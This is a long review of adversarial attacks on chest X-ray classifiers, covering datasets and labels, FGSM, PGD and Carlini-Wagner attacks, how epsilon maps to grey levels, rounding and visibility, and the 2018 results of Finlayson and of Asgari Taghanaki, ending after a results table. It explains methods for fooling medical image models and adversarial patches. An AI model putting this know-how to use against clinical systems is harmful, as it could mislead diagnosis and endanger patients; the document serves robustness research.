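# Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Models: Attack Success, Perturbation Size and Clinical Meaning

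## Chest X-ray classifiers and adversarial attacks: the basics

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that estimates how likely a chest X-ray is to show each of several findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or air trapped around a lung. An adversarial attack is a small, calculated change to the image that makes the estimate wrong. Usually the attacker keeps the change so faint that a person comparing the original and altered images would notice little or nothing.

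The demand for such programs comes from a shortage of radiologists. The chest radiograph is the most common medical imaging study, and *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) notes that emergency and intensive care physicians often interpret the images before a radiologist does. It also cites reading backlogs in the British National Health Service and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the situation in Rwanda, where 11 radiologists served 12 million people in 2015.

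### From image to yes or no

The usual model is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers whose filters are learned from labelled examples. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built a typical one in *CheXpert*. It takes an image of 320 by 320 pixels and outputs 14 probabilities, one for each finding on a fixed list. It is a multi-label classifier, which means the probabilities are separate and need not add up to one, since a patient can have both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Some attack experiments use a simpler model with only two answers, such as pneumonia or normal.

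Each probability starts as a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a score s into a probability: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. A threshold then turns the probability into a yes or a no. Whoever runs the model picks the threshold, and a lower one misses fewer sick patients but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack has to shift the score much less to flip the answer for an image with a probability of 0.52 than for one at 0.99.

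Hospitals can use a classifier's output for triage, second reading and automated reports. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes radiologists who read more than 100 X-ray studies a day and suggests that a model could reorder the queue so that critical cases come first. In second reading, the doctor uses the model's answer as a check on their own. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) listed automated reports among future applications. Language models such as *CXR-LLaVA* now interpret the image directly, and *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes an AI system for reading chest radiographs in clinical practice, with three Chinese hospitals as its prospective sites. A wrong answer does different harm in each role, such as delaying a human reading in triage or competing with one in second reading.

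### Where the labels come from

Four public datasets recur in this literature. In all four, most of the labels come from the text of reports that radiologists had written during care, and nobody looked at most of the images again to label them.

| Dataset | Images | Patients | How the images got their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text mining of reports, 14 diseases |
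| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 | Rule-based labeler on reports, 14 findings |
| PadChest | more than 160,000 | about 67,000 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural text classifier for the rest, 174 findings |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 65,379 | Two automatic labelers on reports, 14 findings |

Wang and colleagues labeled ChestX-ray14 by running two text-mining tools over the radiology reports to find disease names, then using hand-written grammar rules to discard negated or hedged mentions. The CheXpert labeler, built by Irvin and colleagues, keeps hedged mentions. It searches the "Impression" section, where the radiologist sums up, and marks each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. In the CheXpert training set, 15,658 studies are labeled uncertain for pneumonia and 4,576 are labeled positive.

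Bustos and colleagues had physicians label about a quarter of the PadChest reports by hand, then trained a text classifier on those labels. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues published the MIMIC-CXR labels in a companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019). Two tools, NegBio and the CheXpert labeler, produced those labels, according to a later review, *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024). Researchers have since relabelled the same images more finely, with 26 categories and then 40, according to *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025).

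When an attack experiment counts a model's answer as correct, it often means that the answer matches a label that software extracted from a report. Irvin and colleagues objected to ChestX-ray14 as a benchmark for this reason. Their test set of 500 studies uses the majority vote of five radiologists as the ground truth.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training a model and attacking it both require a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a given image. For a single finding, the standard choice is cross-entropy, which is −log p when the finding is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent, where p is the model's predicted probability of the finding. If a patient has a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and the model predicts it with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, but if the probability is 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.3. A multi-label model adds up the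 losses over its findings.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Write x for the image, y for its true label, f for the model, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

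maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and the adversarial example is x + δ. The symbol ‖δ‖∞, the L∞ norm, stands for the largest change to any one pixel. The budget ε caps it, in units that the next section explains. Every pixel may move by up to ε, and there is no limit on how many pixels move. Raising the loss is only a means, though. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the further condition into their definition that the model's answer must actually be wrong.

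Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. In a single step, it raises pixels with a positive entry by ε and lowers pixels with a negative entry by ε. This requires one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training performs at each step.

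The weakness of FGSM is that it trusts a gradient measured at the original image over the whole distance ε, and the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Suppose the budget ε is 4 grey levels (steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale) and α is 1. A pixel that starts at its original value and rises in each of the first four steps reaches the limit. A fifth upward step would leave it there, while a downward step would bring it to 3 levels above its original value. PGD normally starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker runs it from several such points and keeps the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues conjecture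 that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than this, which is why PGD became the usual test of a model's robustness.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced an attack that has no fixed limit on perturbation size and searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. It minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that stays positive until the class the attacker wants has the highest raw score. A constant c sets the balance between the two. Too small a value barely changes the image and too large a value changes it more than necessary, so the attack tries many values and keeps the smallest that works. It then rounds every pixel to a whole grey level, because a stored 8-bit image can hold nothing finer, and counts a success only if the rounded image still fools the model. The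 method is slower than FGSM but generally stronger, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a benchmark for defences.

In medical papers, the name "Carlini and Wagner attack" can refer to a modified version of the original. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that runs PGD steps within a fixed ε and takes only the raw-score penalty from Carlini and Wagner. The experimenter therefore limits the size of the change beforehand, whereas in the original attack that size is a result of the experiment.

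### Why tiny changes add up

It seems odd that a change of one or two grey levels could overturn a diagnosis. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that its weight favours, all the small effects have the same sign and the score shifts by

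ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which equals ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. For a linear model this is the worst that any attacker can do within the budget, and FGSM finds it exactly.

An example with invented numbers shows how image size matters. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. An image has four pixels with weights 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.002. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two, each by ε. The absolute weights sum to 0.008, so the score falls by a negligible 0.00008. If the image is instead 320 by 320, or 102,400 pixels, with the same average absolute weight of 0.002, changing each pixel by ε lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.002 × 102,400, or about 2.05. A pneumothorax score of 1, which is a probability of 0.73, becomes −1.05, a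 probability of 0.26. The classifier no longer reports the finding, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel randomly moves up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels. When all the weights are of equal size, this shift is about 0.006 in this example, 320 times smaller than the shift from the attack. A model can therefore perform well on grainy images and still fail on an image with a computed perturbation that looks no worse.

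The growth with n depends on the average weight staying the same. A model trained on larger images may well learn smaller weights per pixel, so the formula alone does not prove that higher resolution makes a model easier to attack.

Researchers dispute how far the argument applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks behave almost linearly around any image because they are designed that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the strict form of this claim. A common type of network is made of many linear pieces, and in the paper's experiments the original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, with more bends between them than in a random direction. Dong and colleagues also describe an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, in which models learn faint patterns that do predict the label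 in the training data but break under slight changes. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the linear argument shows how small changes add up but leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit in this way.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The formulas above all need the gradient, so they describe white-box attacks, which require full access to the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights. The attacker can send images to the model and use its outputs to design the attack, or can use a transfer attack, which means training or downloading a surrogate model, computing the adversarial example on it and submitting that example to the target. Transfer attacks can work because different networks trained for the same task often make the same mistake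 on the same altered image. Data for training a chest X-ray surrogate is easy to get because the datasets in the table above are open to researchers, though MIMIC-CXR requires registration and a signed agreement.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific answer the attacker chose. With two classes these are the same, because only one wrong answer is possible, but the distinction matters for a multi-label classifier. An untargeted attack may raise the total loss and change several findings at once, which a doctor might well find suspicious. A targeted attack could remove the pneumothorax finding and leave the other 13 outputs unchanged.

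### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly. When a disease is rare, accuracy can be high even if the model never detects it. In ChestX-ray14, 1,353 of the 112,120 images have a pneumonia label, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be nearly 99% accurate.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked images. It is specific to one attack and one ε, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Carlini and Wagner stress that testing with attacks gives an upper bound on a model's robustness but no guarantee. The attack success rate is the share of images the model gets wrong after the attack, but papers differ on which images they count. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 30 of those 90 are still correct after an attack that fixes none of its original mistakes. Robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 67% if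 only the 90 originally correct images count, and 70% if all 100 do.

For rare findings, researchers prefer the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient but means it does not register some attacks. For example, an attack that lowered every raw score by the same amount could push all positive findings below a fixed threshold without changing the ranking or the AUC.

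An attack can also push the AUC below 0.5. For example, if two diseased images score 0.8 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.3, each diseased image outranks each healthy one and the AUC is 1. An attacker who knows the true labels lowers the diseased scores to 0.4 and 0.2 and raises the healthy ones to 0.7 and 0.35. Only one of the four pairs is still in the right order (0.4 against 0.35), so the AUC is 0.25. Heavy random noise would have moved the AUC towards 0.5, because it removes the information in the scores. The attack instead uses the labels to reverse the ranking, and with a large enough perturbation budget it can reduce the AUC to 0. A hospital could not fix this by inverting the model's scores, because that would reverse the ranking of images that had not been attacked.

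## What epsilon measures and how to read it in grey levels

How much brighter or darker a pixel can become under a budget such as ε = 0.02 depends on the numbers a program uses for black and white. 8-bit image files store grey levels from 0 to 255, but software usually rescales them before the image reaches the network, most often to a range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, black and white are 1 unit apart, or 255 grey levels, so ε = 0.02 lets an attack change each pixel by up to 0.02 × 255 = 5.1 grey levels. If they run from −1 to 1, the same 255 levels span 2 units, so the limit is 0.02 × 127.5 = 2.55 grey levels. Two papers can therefore report the same ε even though one attack may change each pixel twice as much as the other.

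Many authors write epsilon as a fraction of 255, for example 8/255. Adding 8/255 to a pixel changes it by 8 grey levels if the image is scaled from 0 to 1, but by only 4 if it is scaled from −1 to 1.

Attack software lets the user choose the pixel scale. According to IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent*, the documentation for one attack tool, pixel values can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, to match the user's data. On a 0 to 255 scale, ε = 0.02 would be a fiftieth of a grey level.

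### Published budgets in one unit

Some papers give the pixel scale, which makes ε easy to convert to grey levels. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested ε from 0.01 to 0.06 on images with pixel values from −1 to 1, so the perturbation limits were about 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels. In *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023) divided every pixel by 255, so their ε of 0.02 is 5.1 grey levels. They took that value from a 2021 study of COVID-19 models by Pal and colleagues, citing it for the claim that 0.02 is the largest change people generally cannot see. If Pal and colleagues used a different pixel scale, the claim about visibility does not apply to Yang's images.

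*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives ε = 0.02 without a pixel scale, so the scale has to be inferred from the paper's public code. In *craft_attack_patch.py*, the script for a separate attack that pastes a visible patch onto the image, pixels run from −1 to 1 and are converted to grey levels by adding 1 and multiplying by 127.5. According to the instructions in the code repository, *adversarial medicine*, the PGD script looks for its target model under the same file name, which suggests that both scripts use the same pixel scale. The PGD attack came from CleverHans, an open-source library whose *attacks module* lists ε beside the minimum and maximum pixel values, which suggests that ε is in the units of the model's input. The budget was therefore probably 2.55 grey levels, although 5.1 remains possible if the PGD script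 used pixels from 0 to 1.

Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1 and varied ε from 0.2/255 to 5/255, but they do not state whether ε refers to that scale or to a 0 to 1 scale. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, do not specify the scale either for their budgets, which range from 2/255 to 32/255. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022) gives chest X-ray results at ε = 10. This presumably means 10 grey levels, because a change of 10 would exceed the full range from black to white on either of the smaller scales.

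| Study | Budget as written | Pixel scale for ε | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | Not stated; code points to −1 to 1 | Probably 2.55, otherwise 5.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.2/255 to 5/255 | Ambiguous | 0.2 to 5, or 0.1 to 2.5 |
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.06 | −1 to 1 | 1.3 to 7.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, after Pal | 0.02 | 0 to 1 for Yang; unconfirmed for Pal | 5.1 for Yang |
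| Curl and colleagues | 2/255 to 32/255 | Ambiguous | 2 to 32, or 1 to 16 |
| *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* | 10 | Presumably 0 to 255 | 10 |

Ambiguity about the pixel scale can change a paper's argument. According to Ma and colleagues, attacks on medical models succeed with budgets below 1/255, while attacks on ordinary photographs often need more than 8/255. If the medical figure is on a −1 to 1 scale and the photograph figure is on a 0 to 1 scale, the gap is about sixteenfold instead of eightfold.

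### From one pixel to the whole image

The budget ε describes only the pixel that changes most. The L2 norm adds up the change over the whole image: square the change at every pixel, add the squares and take the square root. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if every pixel changes by ε, the L2 norm is

√(50,176 × ε²) = 224 × ε

Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 224 grey levels, or 0.88 on a 0 to 1 scale. Networks built for colour photographs usually receive three identical copies of a grey image, one for each colour channel. Counting all three multiplies the norm by √3, to 1.52. An L2 norm is therefore hard to interpret without the pixel scale, the image size and the number of channels.

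The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the typical change with the full brightness range, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change in grey levels, which equals ε when every pixel changes by ε, the maximum allowed. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and doubling ε lowers it by 6 dB.

| Change at every pixel (grey levels) | L2 norm, one channel (grey levels) | PSNR | Steps in a 12-bit image |
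|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67 | 59 dB | 5 |
| 1 | 224 | 48 dB | 16 |
| 2.55 | 571 | 40 dB | 41 |
| 5.1 | 1,142 | 34 dB | 82 |
| 8 | 1,792 | 30 dB | 128 |
| 32 | 7,168 | 18 dB | 514 |

These figures apply to FGSM. PGD changes many pixels by less than ε, so at the same ε its perturbations usually have a smaller L2 norm and its images a higher PSNR.

For images of the same size, PSNR always falls as the L2 norm rises, so reporting both gives no more evidence about image quality than reporting one. Curl and colleagues measured both across 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and budget and found a rank correlation of −1.0, as the formulas imply.

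Neither number shows where the change is. Suppose a square of 15 by 15 pixels becomes 15 grey levels brighter. The L2 norm of this change is 225, almost the same as for a change of one grey level in every pixel of the 224 by 224 image. On a chest X-ray 40 cm wide, the square would be nearly 3 cm across and could look like a growth in the lung. The spread-out change would look like faint grain or go unnoticed.

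### When rounding removes an attack

Attack programs calculate in decimals, but an 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so each pixel is rounded when the image is saved. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.3, the saved value is still 120. If every change is smaller than half a grey level, the saved file is identical to the original and the model's output doesn't change. Larger changes remain in the file but are rounded. FGSM with a budget of 2.55 grey levels moves the same pixel to 122.55 or 117.45, which round to 123 and 117, so the change in the file is 3 levels.

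Ma and colleagues found that PGD already succeeded on nearly all chest X-rays at 0.3/255, one of the smallest budgets in the table. That is 0.3 or 0.15 of a grey level, depending on how pixel values are scaled. If an attacker adds such a small change to an ordinary 8-bit image and saves the result in 8 bits, rounding returns every pixel to its original value. The rounding step in Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this problem.

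Rounding offers less protection when the clean image already contains fractional values. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which may produce a value such as 120.4. That pixel would round to 120, but an increase of 0.3 makes it 120.7, which rounds to 121. If the fractions are evenly spread, a change of 0.3 pushes about 30% of the pixels into the next grey level, so the average change after rounding is still 0.3. For a linear classifier like the one in the previous section, most of the attack's effect on the score would remain after rounding.

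Some programs cut off the decimals instead of rounding. The function that *craft_attack_patch.py* uses to display images does this, so if a pixel starts at 120, a change to 120.3 is displayed as 120, but a change to 119.7 is displayed as 119. Upward changes of less than one level disappear, while equally small downward changes grow to a full level.

Hospitals usually keep radiographs in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, often with 12 bits per pixel. Twelve bits allow 4,096 brightness values, so one 8-bit grey level corresponds to about 16 steps. A change of 0.3 of a grey level is about 5 steps, which the file can store. If the model's software converts the 12-bit values directly to decimals, the change is preserved. If the software makes an 8-bit copy first, the change moves some pixels to the next grey level and is lost in the rest, as with the shrunken image above.

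### How researchers choose a budget

Much of the practice in choosing epsilon comes from research on ordinary photographs. Finlayson and colleagues give no medical reason for choosing 0.02, and they followed an attack procedure that Mądry and colleagues developed on handwritten digits and small photographs. Curl and colleagues doubled epsilon at each step from 2/255 to 32/255, which they describe as ranging from nearly imperceptible to clearly visible. Ma and colleagues use the middle value, 8/255, as their reference point for photographs.

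Ma and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which more than 99% of attacks succeed. That budget measures how fragile a model is, not whether a person would notice the change, although noticing seems unlikely for changes well below one grey level.

The 2022 study of model complexity sets a different budget for each type of image: 10 for chest X-rays, 4 for cross-sectional retinal scans and 1 for magnified photographs of skin. Yang and colleagues wanted the most damaging change that would still go unnoticed. They write that people would easily detect anything above 0.02, but they cite Pal and colleagues for this and report no viewing test of their own.

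Bortsova and colleagues ran a viewing test on chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, colour photographs of the retina and microscope images of lymph node tissue. For each kind of image, they made adversarial examples with FGSM and PGD at six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. The paper's first authors then compared original and altered images side by side and judged how noticeable the changes were. There were too many images to inspect them all, so they viewed a sample at every budget.

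At an epsilon of 0.02, or 2.55 grey levels, the perturbation was already visible on the X-rays, though subtle, and almost imperceptible on the retinal and tissue images. The team chose 0.02 for its later experiments because it was the largest value that still looked subtle on all three, and because it fooled the target models substantially better than 0.01 in most cases.

The test is limited as evidence about radiologists because the judges were the authors, who knew which image was which, and the paper reports no detection rate. However, the side-by-side view made their task easier than that of a radiologist, who would not have the untouched original for comparison. Bortsova and colleagues say the best test would be a blinded study with medical experts, which they did not attempt.

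Bortsova and colleagues also calculated the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The values below, from their supplement, are averages over all test images for FGSM attacks computed on one network, Inception-v3.

| Image type | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | What the authors saw at 0.02 |
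|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.58 | Almost imperceptible |
| Chest X-ray | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.67 | Visible but subtle |
| Lymph node tissue | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | Almost imperceptible |

By SSIM, the retinal images changed most, but the authors noticed the changes most easily on the X-rays. The way SSIM is calculated may explain part of this difference. In a perfectly even grey area, a noise-like change of ε grey levels gives a local score of roughly C / (C + ε²), where C is a constant that equals 58.5 for 8-bit images at the usual settings. For 2.55 grey levels, this is 0.90. If the brightness there already varies by about 20 levels, the same change gives 0.99. Noise therefore lowers SSIM much more in smooth areas than in detailed ones, which fits the high scores for tissue slides full of cells.

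Bortsova and colleagues note that nobody has established an SSIM value below which people start to see a change. They suggest that colour, contrast, evenness and resolution all affect visibility, and recommend tuning ε separately for each type of image. The X-rays in their test were 256 pixels wide and the retinal images 512. If a screen shows both at the same size, the perturbation's grain is twice as coarse on the X-ray, which could make the perturbation easier to see.

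Bortsova and colleagues' result also casts doubt on the perturbation budget in the COVID-19 experiment. Yang and colleagues treat changes of 5.1 grey levels as generally imperceptible on chest X-rays, but Bortsova and colleagues could see changes of 2.55. On Bortsova's scale, 5.1 grey levels is ε = 0.04, where the SSIM for X-rays is 0.82. The two groups used different images and image sizes, so this does not prove that Yang's changes were visible, but Yang and colleagues' claim needs a viewing test on their own images.

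### Noise, displays and faint signs of disease

Every radiograph already contains noise because X-ray photons reach the detector at random. A pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N, which is 1/√N of the signal. Suppose that brightness follows the logarithm of the exposure and that the range from black to white covers a hundredfold difference in exposure. One grey level is then a change of about 1.8% in exposure. With 1,000 photons per pixel, the noise is 3.2%, or about 1.75 grey levels, so a perturbation of one grey level would be smaller than the noise.

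A one-level perturbation becomes larger than the photon noise when the image shrinks to the network's input size. If the original is 2,688 pixels wide and the network's version is 224, each new pixel is the average of 144 old ones. Averaging reduces independent noise twelvefold, to about 0.15 grey levels, so the perturbation is nearly seven times as large as the noise. These round numbers are illustrative. Real noise depends on the dose, the part of the chest and the image processing, and averaging removes less of it if neighbouring pixels share some noise, as they may.

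Bortsova and colleagues also confirmed on trained chest X-ray models that random noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size. They randomly rearranged the pixel changes within each perturbation, which kept their sizes but destroyed the pattern. At 2.55 grey levels, the shuffled changes left the models' average AUC at 0.75, the same as on clean images. At 7.7 levels, the average fell only to between 0.72 and 0.74.

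Whether a radiologist can see a perturbation of a given ε depends partly on the display. Windowing, a standard control on medical image viewers, stretches part of the brightness range over the full range from black to white. If a radiologist displays only a quarter of a 12-bit image's range, a change of 16 steps appears as four grey levels instead of one. Narrowing the window could therefore make an invisible perturbation obvious.

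Part 14 of the DICOM standard defines how medical displays should turn pixel values into light. It uses the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference in brightness that an average viewer can detect in a striped test pattern on a plain background. For a display that runs from 1 to 350 candelas per square metre, a reasonable range for diagnostic work, the standard's formula gives about 580 just-noticeable differences. Spread over 255 steps, that is about 2.3 per grey level, so a change of one grey level can be visible under ideal conditions. This calculation cannot predict what a radiologist would notice, because ribs, blood vessels and noise hide much of an adversarial perturbation.

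Signs of disease can be almost as faint as the perturbations. A soft-tissue nodule (a small round growth) 1 cm thick lets through roughly 14% less of the X-ray beam than the lung tissue it replaces. With the hundredfold exposure range above, this difference is about 8 grey levels. X-rays that scatter inside the body add haze and could reduce it to about 4 grey levels.

A pneumothorax often appears as a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. If a 40 cm image shrinks to 224 pixels, each pixel covers 1.8 mm. A line half a millimetre wide that was 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings would then be only about 3 levels brighter. Contrast varies widely between patients and processing systems, but several perturbation budgets in the table are as large as these estimates.

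With a large enough budget, an attacker can remove the sign of disease from the image. If a nodule has a contrast of 4 grey levels, a budget of 4 allows the attacker to subtract it pixel by pixel and leave what looks like ordinary lung. The original label would then no longer describe the image, and a model that reported no nodule would be correct about the image even though the patient still has one. FGSM and PGD are not designed to do this and usually spread their changes across the whole image.

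Bortsova and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks, which keep the medical content of an image, from manipulations that add or remove signs of disease. They argue that small, bounded noise is guaranteed to look realistic and cannot alter the image unpredictably. This holds only if ε is well below the contrast of the sign being diagnosed.

Once ε reaches half of a nodule's contrast, no model can be robust on both a healthy image and a copy with that nodule added. For example, if the nodule adds 4 grey levels, an attacker with ε = 2 can add half of it to the healthy image or remove half of it from the copy. Both attacks produce the same picture, but one is labelled "healthy" and the other "nodule", so any model must misclassify one of them.

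Finlayson, Ma, Bortsova, Yang, Curl and their colleagues did not base their budgets on a clinical quantity such as lesion contrast or radiographic noise. Bortsova's visibility rule comes closest to doing so, but a change can be hard to see and still be large compared with a faint lesion. The change of 2.55 grey levels that looked subtle on X-rays is more than half the contrast of the 4-level nodule in this example.

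## The first tests on chest X-rays in 2018

In April 2018, Finlayson and colleagues published attacks on three medical classifiers. One detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays, one diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, and one melanoma on magnified photographs of skin. For each classifier, the team took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it on medical images.

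The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14. The diseased group contained every image with a pneumothorax label, alone or alongside other findings. The healthy group contained images labelled "no finding", except those from patients who also had a pneumothorax image. The team put about 85% of the patients in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no patient appeared in both.

This selection made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, because it left out X-rays that show some other disease but no pneumothorax. The classes were also unbalanced: ChestX-ray14 has 60,361 images with no finding and about 5,300 with pneumothorax, so a program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would be right about 92% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean images was only slightly better, at 94.9%. Its AUC of 0.937 is stronger evidence that it had learned to recognise the disease.

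The team used PGD with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02 to try to push the model toward the wrong answer on every test image. They also tried visible patches.

| Images given to the X-ray model | Accuracy | AUC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0.000 | 100% |
| PGD, transfer | 15.1% | 0.014 | 92.6% |
| Patch cut from a real X-ray | 92.1% | 0.539 | 95.8% |
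| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0% | 0.000 | 98.8% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 9.7% | 0.004 | 83.3% |

With white-box access, PGD made the model misclassify every image it had classified correctly, and with higher confidence than before. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a radiologist would therefore have missed these errors.

The transfer attack used a second, independently trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Accuracy fell to 15.1% and the AUC to 0.014. The surrogate had the same design as the target, which gave the attacker an advantage. Finlayson and colleagues consider this match realistic because most published medical models are retrained versions of a few well-known networks, which an attacker could guess.

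The team informally judged the PGD images to be imperceptible, but Bortsova and colleagues could see changes on chest X-rays at what was probably the same perturbation budget.

### Patches that work on any image

PGD calculates a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker needs access to every file before it reaches the model. An adversarial patch is a single small picture that the attacker can paste onto any image. The budget ε does not apply to the patch, so its pixels can take any value, but the rest of the image stays unchanged.

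Finlayson and colleagues made their patches with a 2017 method by Brown and colleagues, which solves

maximise the average of log P(ŷ | A(p, X, L, T)) over X, L and T

Here p is the patch, X is a training image, L is a location, T is a rotation and scaling, and ŷ is the answer the attacker wants. The function A pastes the transformed patch onto the image. The program draws a random image, location and rotation, pastes the patch, and calculates how to change each pixel of the patch to make ŷ more likely. It repeats this with new draws until the patch works almost anywhere on almost any image. The scaling factor was 0.4. If this is relative to the width of the image, a square patch would cover 16% of the picture.

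A patch this large hides part of the chest, so it could cause errors by covering the disease. As a control, the team cut patches of the same size from the real X-rays that the model had assigned to the target class with the highest probability. Accuracy was 92.1% with these natural patches and 0% with the adversarial patch, which suggests that the computed pattern caused the errors.

The natural patches also seem to have destroyed most of the model's ability to detect pneumothorax. With them, the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to guessing, and the accuracy of 92.1% is about what a program would get by always answering "no pneumothorax". Unlike the adversarial patches, however, they did not make the model call healthy lungs diseased.

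An attacker could in principle apply a patch before the image is taken. As part of a wider argument about insurance fraud, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor sticking one on the lens of a retinal camera. An X-ray machine has no such lens, so an attacker would need an object that blocks X-rays in the right pattern. The experiment tested only digital patches, which anyone looking at the X-ray would notice.

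### Ten attacks on two networks

Later in 2018, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh compared a much wider range of methods in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained two large networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, from scratch on ChestX-ray14, after reducing its 14 labels to one that recorded whether the image showed any disease.

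The test set had 200 images, 93 with a disease label and 107 without. On clean images, the networks were right 70% to 73% of the time, while always answering "no disease" would have scored 53.5%. With only 200 images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between the networks may be due to chance.

The team also built a second version of each network with a different kind of pooling. Pooling layers shrink an image as it passes through the network by replacing each small window of values with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean. The team expected average pooling to weaken attacks that rely on a few extreme pixels.

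The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. For the last column, the team computed the altered images on one network and tested them on the other.

| Attack | Accuracy, same network | Accuracy, other network |
|---|---|---|
| Five gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.43 to 0.59 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.10 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.81 |
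| Gaussian noise | 0.14 to 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| Local search for sensitive pixels | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Single pixel | 0.70 to 0.73 (unchanged) | 0.70 to 0.73 (unchanged) |

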